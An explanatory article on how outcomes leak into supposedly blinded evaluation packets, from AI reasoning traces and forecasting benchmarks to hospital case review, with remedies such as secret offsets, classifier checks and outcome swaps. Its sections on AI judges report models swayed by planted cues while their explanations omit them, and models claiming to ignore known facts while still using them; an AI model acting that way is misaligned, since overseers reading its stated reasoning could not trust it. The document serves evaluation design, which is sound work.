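A grader who reads a single trace has less information than TRACT, which compares ten traces for each question. If one of the ten is far longer than the others, or if they end in different words, the model was probably unsure, but a grader can't see either sign in one trace. The group of features that mostly compares vocabulary across traces reached 80% by itself on the mathematics problems. These features may also reveal the answer, because the last remaining step of a solution often contains the result, and traces that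 end in the same words may simply have reached the same answer.

Errors are even easier to predict when the answers are left in view. On unaltered traces, combining TRACT with the detector that counts matching answers raised the AUC on the tracking task from 84% to 97% for Nemotron-30B and from 45% to 72% for Amazon Nova Pro. Showing a grader several attempts at one problem therefore reveals more than showing one, even if the grader has no answer key.

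The model of bias from the medical examples can be used to estimate how much a grader's ratings could be biased at an AUC of 68%. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, the scores follow bell curves, and the grader rates the same reasoning 30 points lower when she is sure that the answer was wrong. She would guess correctly about 63% of the time. The remaining bias would be about 8 points if she treated each guess as certain, and about 3 points if she updated by Bayes' rule. The 30 points come from doctors who judged medical care, so the figure for graders of AI reasoning could be quite different.

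Some of TRACT's success must also come from how hard the questions are. TRACT gives each question one score, and a model's attempts at a hard question will tend to be long, hesitant and inconsistent. A reader who saw only the question might have predicted many of the same errors. None of the eight detectors works from the question alone, so the comparison can't show how much the traces add to what a grader would expect from the question.

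## Why results are harder to hide in text written by AI

A reasoning trace can't leak a result if the model wrote the trace before the result existed. But models also write a lot of text with access to the result. A developer may show a model the correct answer and ask for an explanation, or a hospital may give a model a whole medical record and ask for a summary of one decision. The reader may also be a model, and it may have learned the result in training. Most of the experiments on these problems used hidden information other than outcomes, such as a secret word or a person's gender.

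### Writing with the answer in view

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning traces that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for the same 935 maths problems under two conditions. In one, the model saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and was asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer, and they call a trace *answer-first* if it states the answer within its first 20%. The share of answer-first traces was 26.6% when the model hadn't seen the answer and 47.4% when it had.

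An early answer therefore suggests that the writer already knew it. If half of a grader's traces come from models that had seen the answer, an answer-first trace has a 64% chance of being one of them. If the answer appears in the first 5% of the trace, the chance is 76%.

Every answer in this comparison was right, so the comparison doesn't show that a grader could tell right answers from wrong ones. But when a model fails to solve a problem, some developers give it the correct answer and keep the resulting trace only if it ends in that answer. A grader who recognises such a trace can infer that its answer is right without checking the steps.

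Asking a model to reach a given answer seems to matter more than showing it the answer. Lee's team trained models on the traces and tested them on new problems. Training on traces written to reach the answer lowered the score by 16.2 points, but the loss was only about one point when the answer was visible and the request was neutral. Likewise, a request to explain why a patient died might influence a model's summary of the medical record more than seeing that the patient died, though the experiment covered only maths and code.

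Telling a model not to reveal a fact may not be enough to hide it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and had them write several kinds of text. Each model then read two of its texts, written with different secret words, and chose the one that went with a given word. Random guesses would be right half the time.

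| Model | Story, told not to reveal the word | Story, told to avoid anything associated with it | Essay | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 50% | 50% |

No story contained its secret word, but the subject and setting revealed it, as when one model wrote about a slender stringed instrument. The stricter instruction pushed most scores far below 50%, because the stories had moved so far from the secret that the reader usually picked the wrong word. This is still a leak, because someone who reversed every guess about GPT-5.4's stories would have been right 91% of the time.

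A model told not to reveal the death when summarising a fatal case might similarly produce an oddly cheerful summary. A reviewer who read several of these could learn that the cheerfulness meant the patient had died. But someone writing a medical summary has far fewer choices than someone writing a story, who can decide almost everything, so the rates in the table probably overestimate the rates in case review.

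Models can also fail to write from the viewpoint of someone who knows less than they do. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters in short scenes that included speech the character couldn't hear or messages it couldn't read. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, repeated them in most of its replies, though it almost never used speech in a language the character didn't understand. A model asked to describe a hospital case as the doctor saw it at the time must likewise leave out what the doctor didn't know.

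The most direct evidence about outcomes comes from forecasting. Researchers sometimes test AI forecasters on past events, using questions they generate afterward from news reports. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that even simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and they supply details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street.

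### The same conclusion in several places

An editor who deletes a conclusion in one place may leave it in another, as with the maths traces in which the answer appeared well before the last line. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, counted how often this happens with private information. They gave AI assistants routine tasks, such as preparing an expense report, using records that revealed something sensitive about a person only when combined. The task didn't require the assistant to mention it. Four models did 1,000 tasks each.

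| | Final answer revealed it | Final answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace revealed it | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace did not | 402 | 303 |

An editor who checked only the final answers would have judged 743 outputs clean, but the trace revealed the conclusion in 440 of them (59% of the 743, or 11% of all outputs). Checking only the traces would have been about as bad. AI models assigned the labels, but people who reviewed a sample of the benchmark agreed with about 90% of them.

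These rates don't show how often a blinded packet would reveal an outcome, because the hidden fact here was a private attribute and the assistants weren't told to conceal it. Medical records also repeat information, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But when a model writes out its reasoning, the editor has to search that as well as the answer, and the reasoning is often longer.

### Judges that remember the result

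Removing every clue from a packet doesn't help if the AI judge saw the result during training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that cleaning a dataset is not enough when the results are already in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The risk is greater for published studies, public events and well-known maths problems than for private medical records, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

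One way to check for such memories is to give the model only the details that identify the case. The test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) prompts a model for what it recalls, given only a company's name and a date. The model is expected to commit to an answer if it has memorized the outcome and to decline otherwise.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, applied a similar test to the American economy. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked models whether growth had been above or below an annual rate of 2%. The main comparison models, whose training text ended before the outcome, scored an AUC of 48%. Six of seven ordinary models scored higher by more than chance could easily explain, so they probably remembered some of the outcomes.

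However, a model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 60% on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have memorized. Some dates are easier to guess than others, so anyone who compared that score with 50% would have wrongly concluded that the model had memorized them. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to measure whether memorization improved forecasts based on central-bank documents, but they had too little data to tell.

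An organisation can choose a judge whose training ended before the event, but published cutoff dates aren't fully reliable. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it normally responded that it knew of none, but when told that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since people were already discussing the visit in October. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

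Even a judge with no memory of an event can sometimes deduce its result from the fact that the result is already known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the answer is being marked in 2025 can deduce that it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting test, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. The choice of cases gives away the result, as it does when a hospital reviews mostly bad outcomes.

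### Telling a judge to ignore what it knows

Telling the judge to disregard the result was only a partial remedy in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on over 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were settled before any of the models finished training, and others after all of them had. The researchers told the models to use nothing they knew from after the start of 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance between them.

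The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training didn't. (The error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, so always answering 50% gives 0.25.) On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

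When the models wrote out their reasoning, over 98% of the traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, so a person checking whether the models had followed the instruction would have found almost nothing wrong. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because heavily reported events are harder to set aside.

Instructions to ignore a fact can fail even when the fact is in the prompt and not in the model's memory. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from those it gave without seeing race or gender. Distances are in log-odds, where 1.1 is the difference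 between even odds and odds of 3 to 1.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The full case, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The full case, with a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, then a redacted version to judge instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those a blinded model would have given, although the instructions did reduce some of the models' systematic preferences for particular groups.

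Newer models may be better at ignoring an outcome they have been told. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models how 90 everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and estimate how likely it had looked beforehand. Hindsight bias would make these estimates too high. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) instead gave slightly lower estimates than when they hadn't been told the outcome. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify the cause.

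These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li's team. A judge can find and discount an outcome stated in its prompt, but it may not be able to tell which of its judgments come from memory. Jhang also asked for probabilities rather than ratings of a decision, so the models might still show outcome bias when rating decisions.

### Judges that follow cues without mentioning them

AI judges seem prone to something like outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is right. Much evidence also indicates that small cues can change an AI judge's verdict. In the experiments below, researchers planted labels or notes that had no bearing on quality, and none of these cues was a leaked outcome.

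In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up test of one model, warning it to disregard the extra details didn't reduce the effect.

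With GPT-4.1, a very low earlier score had little more effect than a fairly low one. The judge seems to have reacted to a failing score without giving much weight to how low it was. If AI judges treat leaked outcomes in the same way, a weak clue could do nearly as much harm as a strong one. This happened with the human reader who treated a 75% chance of death as a certainty.

A misleading cue can sway a judge even when the judge has access to better evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that could run code and query databases to check whether another model had completed a task. They added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the task. In about 70% of these reversals by two Claude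 models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success did. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. A false report is closer to a leaked outcome than a random score is, because it is about whether the work succeeded. But the report also claimed an expert's authority, which a stray clue in a packet usually lacks.

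An AI judge's explanation may not reveal that a cue influenced its choice. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), two older models chose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. None of the models' explanations mentioned the labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) also found that uninformative labels changed both AI judges' rankings and the reasons they gave for them.

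This weakens one of the most useful parts of a guess test, asking evaluators why they guessed as they did. But Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a brief reason, so the judges might have admitted to noticing the labels if asked directly.

AI judges may also find clues that people would miss, but this is less certain. The neuroscience models learned from reversed text, which suggests that AI judges can use patterns quite unlike the ones people use. A better reader can also extract more from the same text. Holtzman and West found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories to the right secret, while DeepSeek itself matched 78%. But their readers were models, so the results can't show whether a person would have noticed less.

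### Training against a blinded judge

A developer may train a model by rewarding it for high ratings from a blinded AI judge. If the judge gives higher ratings when the wording suggests that the answer was right, training will favour such wording, even if nobody intended it. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work in which AI verifiers became less robust as developers trained a model against them. This suggests that training can exploit a judge's weaknesses, but not that models do so by signalling their results.

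The model of bias used for the medical examples suggests that the danger is limited, because a leak matters only if the judge believes more strongly in right answers than in wrong ones. A confident phrase that earns higher ratings is just as useful when the answer is wrong, so training should spread it to every trace. The judge would then overrate every trace, but the phrase would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A lasting leak would need a signal that is hard to produce after a mistake, such as a final check that works out, but such a check is arguably good reasoning rather than a leak.

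Training can pass on unintended habits. Lee's team trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces written with the answer in view and another on those written without it. Neither copy saw the answers during testing, yet the first gave an answer-first trace 48.7% of the time and the second 36.5%. In the first copy's traces, an early answer appeared in 74% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones. These traces would have misled a judge who had learned from the original ones to associate early answers with correct ones.

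### Rewriting by another model

Having a second model reword the text might remove some of the first writer's clues, but models sometimes leave in even simple ones. Christian and Mazor let models rewrite a case without the person's race or gender and send it to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1's rewritten cases never stated either, but 18% or 33% of them, depending on the instruction, still contained "he" or "she". For Qwen, the figures were 65% and 78%. Clues to an outcome are usually less obvious than a pronoun. As with the research summaries, rewording also keeps the first writer's choice of details.

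Text can carry traces of its writer that a filter for meaning won't catch. In a study of *subliminal learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model with a particular preference, such as a liking for owls, write sequences of numbers, then trained another model on the numbers. The second model picked up the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. The effect largely disappeared when the two models didn't share the same starting model. The study doesn't show that a judge could recover an outcome from reworded text, because the second model picked up a preference rather than an outcome, and did so by training on a large amount of text rather than reading one packet.

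### Where AI text is easier to blind

Results are in some ways easier to hide in text written by AI than in a medical record. A developer can store a model's forecast and reasoning before the event happens. Paleka and colleagues call forecasting before the result exists the gold standard, though it can mean waiting months or years. A maths problem requires no wait, because the developer can save the model's reasoning trace before anyone checks the answer.

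If a model has already seen the result, the developer can discard the text and have a fresh copy write it again without the result. A human clerk who has read about a patient's death can't forget it before writing the summary, but a hospital could give a fresh copy of the model only the entries written before the decision, so the death couldn't influence its wording. When Lee's team trained a model on maths traces written without the answer, its score on the later test barely changed, from 95.2% before the training to 95.1% after.

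A fresh copy of the model can judge a properly redacted case blind, because the result isn't in its prompt. Instructing a copy that has seen the result to ignore it doesn't achieve this. But a fresh copy still has whatever it learned in training, so using one doesn't help with a famous case whose result it already knows.

For famous cases, researchers have built models that can't have learned the outcome in training. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained each of their chat models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar family and reports that text from after a model's cutoff became steadily harder for the model to predict, as expected if it had never seen such text. However, the versions that Arunkumar and colleagues tested have only 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current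 standards, so they may be unable to judge a difficult decision.

A fixed format can hide more because it leaves the writer fewer choices. In Holtzman and West's experiment, short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, and five-paragraph essays revealed it clearly for only one model of five. But the jokes hid the word because they hardly varied. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. A reasoning trace that uniform, like a vague one, would give evaluators little reasoning to judge. A practical format would have to fix the order and length of the text but let the argument vary.

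AI judges also make leaks much easier to measure. A developer can run the same AI judge on a case with and without a clue and compare the ratings, which shows the clue's effect on that single case. A hospital can't do this with a physician, who can't forget the case before judging it again without the nurse's entry. The comparison is also easy to repeat. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected more than 185,000 usable ratings.

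However, those ratings covered only 20 texts, and the researchers rightly based their margins of error on the number of texts rather than the number of ratings. As with guess tests on people, a developer still needs many different cases to learn how often packets leak. The developer also needs to test some human readers to learn what the packets reveal to people.

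## Preventing leaks and finding those that remain

An organisation can prevent many leaks by controlling when people write the text, who prepares the packet, what form it takes and which cases it includes. Some clues will still get through, so it also needs ways to find them. The evidence for these measures is uneven and is strongest for controlling when people write the text.

### Preparing the packet

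The surest protection is to save the text before anyone knows the result, as a journal does with a registered report. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter at the European Court of Human Rights. While a case is pending, the court often publishes a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. After the ruling, it sets out the facts again in its judgment. The researchers trained programs on one version or the other to predict whether the court found a violation, then tested them on the same 540 cases from 2019. One program was right 92% of the time with the facts written after the ruling and 65% with those written before. Always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time.

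Not all of that difference is leakage, because the later text also includes the government's side. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a simpler program did about as well after the researchers trimmed the later text to match the length of the earlier one. Medvedeva and colleagues suspect that the ruling affects how the court words the facts, but their experiment can't separate this from the effect of adding the government's side.

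A copy of the text should be saved at the time, because a document's date doesn't guarantee that it contains no later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. A third of the 38,879 pages contained later information, and for 41% of the questions at least one page revealed the answer. One 2016 article, for example, appeared beside a list of related stories that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The researchers recommend frozen copies of web pages, though they didn't test this. A hospital could similarly save a copy of the patient's record whenever a doctor decides whether to move the patient to intensive care.

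If the packet needs a summary, someone who doesn't know the result should write it, so that the writer can't hint at the result unintentionally. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by tapping his hoof. He usually succeeded even when his trainer left the room. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer answer. The onlookers had been showing him when to stop without realising it. The evidence for written text is more recent and less direct. In the maths traces, for example, a model that had seen the answer stated it early nearly twice as often.

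Somebody still has to open the full record to find when the decision was made. The hospital can have one clerk delete every entry made after the decision and another write the summary from what is left. The second clerk never sees the result, so the summary's wording can't give it away. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends a similar arrangement for psychology experiments, in which a data manager hides the results and an analyst plans the analysis.

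Every packet should use the same template, with the same headings and time span, and "not recorded" wherever something is missing. This hides clues that reviewers could otherwise take from the thickness of a record, the order of events and gaps in the notes. The best evidence comes from the CAP prostate trial, where reviewers' accuracy in guessing a man's trial arm fell almost to chance after the writers adopted stricter rules.

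Finally, the hospital should mix cases that ended well with cases that ended badly and tell reviewers the proportions. The support for this step comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. In the earlier example, reviewers who knew that the hospital mostly reviewed bad outcomes took about 20 points off every decision. With an even mix, they would initially assume a 50% chance of a bad outcome instead of 72%, but the true rate was 5%, so they would still take off 13 or 14 points. Matching the true rate would be fairer, but it would require 19 good cases for every bad one. The hospital should also draw each batch at random. If reviewers know that a batch of 20 contains exactly ten deaths, someone who has identified all ten can deduce that the other patients lived.

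### Secret offsets in physics

Physicists often can't hide the data from the people who analyse it, so they disguise the answer. Klein and Roodman describe how this worked in KTeV, an experiment that measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. The analysts' software didn't show them the true value. It showed

*displayed value = (1 or −1) × true value + C*

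A program chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. Theorists expected a true value between a few and about 15 ten-thousandths, while the program drew C from a bell curve with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, so the analysts could infer almost nothing about the true value from the displayed one. They could still compare the data with simulations and correct for flaws in the detector, because the offset didn't affect that work. While the sign was secret, they couldn't tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the result, but the team had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating the errors. The team removed the offset a week before it announced the result.

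The offset guards against the common habit of looking for mistakes until the answer seems right and then stopping. But the result can still leak. In BABAR, an experiment on a similar asymmetry in other particles, an offset hid the numerical answer, but an ordinary graph of decay times would have shown the asymmetry, so the researchers had to disguise the graph as well.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) proposed in *Nature* that other sciences adopt such methods. In a passage quoted in Christensen's post for the research-transparency group BITSS, they suggest that a program alter the data values, the labels or both while the team analyzes the data. Before seeing the real result, the team agrees to publish it, whatever it is. The team may do more analysis later but should label it "post-blind".

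When someone can alter a result without changing the rest of the material, evaluators could judge the decision from the altered version. A journal could send referees a paper's tables with the treatment labels scrambled, so they could judge the analysis as well as the methods. A hospital comparing two wards could hide which was which until its analysts had decided which patients to exclude.

An offset doesn't suit the review of a single medical case, because a death affects too many entries in the record. Klein and Roodman also warn that none of their techniques works when people select events by inspecting them one at a time, much as a case reviewer does.

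A cruder version might work, in which the hospital cuts each record at the decision, adds a random ending and tells reviewers that it is random. The ending might still sway them, as random scores swayed AI judges, but cases that really ended badly would be no more likely than others to get a bad ending. The ratings would therefore be noisier but would not favour decisions that turned out well. MacCoun and Perlmutter think researchers should test how well blinding methods work, and a hospital would need to test this one before relying on it.

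### Three checks besides guessing

A guess test can only detect what evaluators notice and are willing to report. In a *classifier check*, an organisation trains one program to predict results from whole packets and another to predict them from the decision-time information alone, then tests both on cases they haven't seen. If the first does clearly better, the packets probably leak.

The second program provides the benchmark, as the second set of guesses does in a guess test. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes forecasts of how lawsuits would end, based only on documents filed before the outcome. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right for 45%. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right at least 95% of the time. Someone who compared these figures with 45% might have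 wrongly reported a leak.

A classifier can also miss a leak. In the court experiment, one kind of program scored 92% on the later text for 2019 but only 56% for 2020, worse than its 62% on the earlier text. Always answering "violation" would have scored 67%. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a change in the court's cases or practices but couldn't explain the drop. A team with data from 2020 alone would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the later text didn't reveal the outcome. A classifier can also detect a leak that biases nobody, because it may use patterns that no human reader would notice.

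An *outcome swap* measures how much a clue changes ratings. The researcher makes two copies of a packet that differ only in a planted clue, such as a night-time call to relatives in one and a routine call about visiting hours in the other, and randomly assigns each reviewer one copy. The patient and the care are the same, so an average difference in ratings must come from the clue. To estimate the bias in real packets, the researcher multiplies this difference by the share of bad cases that contain the clue minus the share of good cases that do. If the night-time call lowers ratings by 10 points and appears in 60% of bad cases and 20% of good ones, the estimated bias is 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4 points. The FORCE test applies a similar method to programs that look for wrong answers.

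The routine call matters because any added entry might affect a rating. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable control to test whether hints from a small AI model helped a larger one solve hard maths problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, the larger model solved 39.2% of the problems when given hints written for the same problem, 23.9% with hints written for a different problem and 19.0% with no hints. About a quarter of the improvement therefore came from having any hint at all.

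An outcome swap requires false records, so researchers should use copies that can't affect a real doctor, and tell the reviewers afterwards. Physicists tag each false event they plant in their data so that they can remove it later, and a hospital should tag its false records for the same reason.

A *sensitivity analysis by guess* uses answers from a guess test. It measures how much higher evaluators rated cases with good outcomes than cases with bad ones, then compares that gap between correct and wrong guesses. A larger gap among correct guesses can suggest that knowing the outcome biased the ratings, but it can also appear without any bias.

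Suppose again that half of all decisions are sound, and that 70% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones turn out well. A reviewer who has found no clue to the outcomes gives every sound decision 80 points and every unsound one 50. When asked to guess the outcomes, she says that the sound decisions turned out well and the unsound ones badly. Among her correct guesses, every good outcome followed a sound decision and every bad outcome an unsound one, so decisions that turned out well scored 30 points higher than those that turned out badly. Among her wrong guesses, they scored 30 points lower. The analysis would suggest a large bias, even though the outcomes did not affect her ratings.

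Comparing reviewers who read the same packet is better, because they are all rating the same care. If those who think the patient died give lower ratings, worse care can't be the reason. But harsh reviewers may also be pessimistic about patients, and some reviewers may have guessed "died" because they had just given a low rating. An outcome swap avoids both problems by randomly choosing which reviewers see the clue.

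### Automated leakage judges

Developers who have too many AI-written texts to check by hand can use another model to look for leaks. Labiad's team did this to check that a small model wasn't solving the problems and passing on the answers in its hints. The judge model flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint.

However, this judge looked only for a stated answer. It was told to answer "yes" if a hint contained the correct answer or an equivalent value, and "no" if it gave only a method or a partial set-up. One problem asked for a formula that counts the ways to share balls among five jugglers, then for the number of ways to share 25. One hint gave the whole formula, but under the judge's rules this wasn't a leak because the hint didn't include the final number, 926. The rule made sense for hints, which are supposed to help. But a judge with the same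 rule would pass the nurse's entry about calling the daughter, because it never states that the patient died.

Other judges have broader instructions. *MemLeak* (2026) describes a panel of three models that decides whether a response "reveals, implies, or relies on" a fact that an AI assistant was supposed to forget. El Lahib and colleagues' judge graded web pages from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (a direct answer), with 2 for a weak hint. It also counted revealing absences, such as the lack of any war in a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025. Its grades matched people's on 76% of 134 pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and when they differed, it was usually by only one grade.

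An AI forecaster was more accurate when it was given pages with high grades. On 93 questions, its average squared error was 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4 and 0.242 with clean pages, which is hardly better than if it had always answered 50%. But the same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

A judge that looks for hints of the result usually has to know the result, which may lead it to see hints in innocent details. If it knows that a patient died, it may treat a routine blood test as a warning sign. One possible safeguard is to run the judge twice on each packet, once with the true result and once with the opposite, and see how many more hints it finds for the true one.

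Many packets can contain a leak even when few documents do. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-6.1 Sol checked 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and flagged 137 (1.37%) for stating facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results it had cleared. That sample is too small to exclude a miss rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 more leaks. If leaks are independent, a forecaster who reads 50 results that passed the filter has a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak.

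The number of leaks also doesn't show how much harm they did. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes weighting each leaked claim by how much it contributed to the model's prediction.

### An invented audit of 200 cases

In an invented example, a hospital wants to rate 200 past decisions to keep a patient on an ordinary ward. Half of the patients died within 30 days, and the reviewers know this proportion. The reviewers' packets include notes up to the next morning, because doctors often write down their reasons hours after deciding. An automated judge finds the word "deceased" in three packets, and a clerk removes it.

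Before the audit, the hospital decides that it will use the ratings only if the 95% confidence interval for the bias from leaks is entirely below 3 points on a 100-point scale.

The analysts start with the classifier check. They divide the cases into five groups, train a program on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every case. With decision-time information alone, the program predicts 128 of the 200 outcomes correctly (64%). With the whole packet, it predicts 152 (76%), correcting 34 earlier errors and making 10 new ones. The improvement of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6, so the packets probably leak.

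To find out whether people notice, the hospital gives each case to two reviewers. One reads the whole packet and the other reads only the decision-time information. Both rate the decision and then estimate the chance that the patient died. With the whole packet, the average estimate is 61% for patients who died and 39% for those who lived, a gap of 22 points. With decision-time information alone, the averages are 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points, so the leak accounts for the other 12.

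Next, the researchers take copies of some packets and add a false statement that the patient died or went home. Ratings are 30 points lower when the statement reports a death. The leak therefore adds about 3.6 points of bias (12% of 30). If the 30 points are exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.3 points, so the packets fail.

Most reviewers who suspected a death mention a night-time call to relatives. These calls appear in 50 of the 100 bad cases and 20 of the 100 good ones. A second outcome swap shows that adding a call lowers ratings by 11 points. Multiplying this by the 30-percentage-point difference in frequency gives 3.3 points, so the calls explain most of the bias.

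The hospital discards the ratings. The clerk deletes everything written after each decision except the doctor's own explanation, and removes any mention of later events from the explanation. In six packets, this also deletes the only record of when the doctor had asked a senior colleague for advice, so the clerk adds a line to the template for such advice. New reviewers then repeat the test.

| Measure | First packets | Revised packets |
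|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy with decision-time information only | 64% | 64% |
| Classifier's accuracy with the whole packet | 76% | 66% |
| Gap in reviewers' estimates with decision-time information only | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gap in reviewers' estimates with the whole packet | 22 points | 12 points |
| Bias from the leak, with 95% confidence interval | 3.6 points (1.9 to 5.3) | 0.6 points (−1.1 to 2.3) |

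The interval is now entirely below 3 points, so the hospital uses the new ratings. It doesn't rank doctors whose average scores differ by less than 3 points, because the leak could still account for most of that difference.
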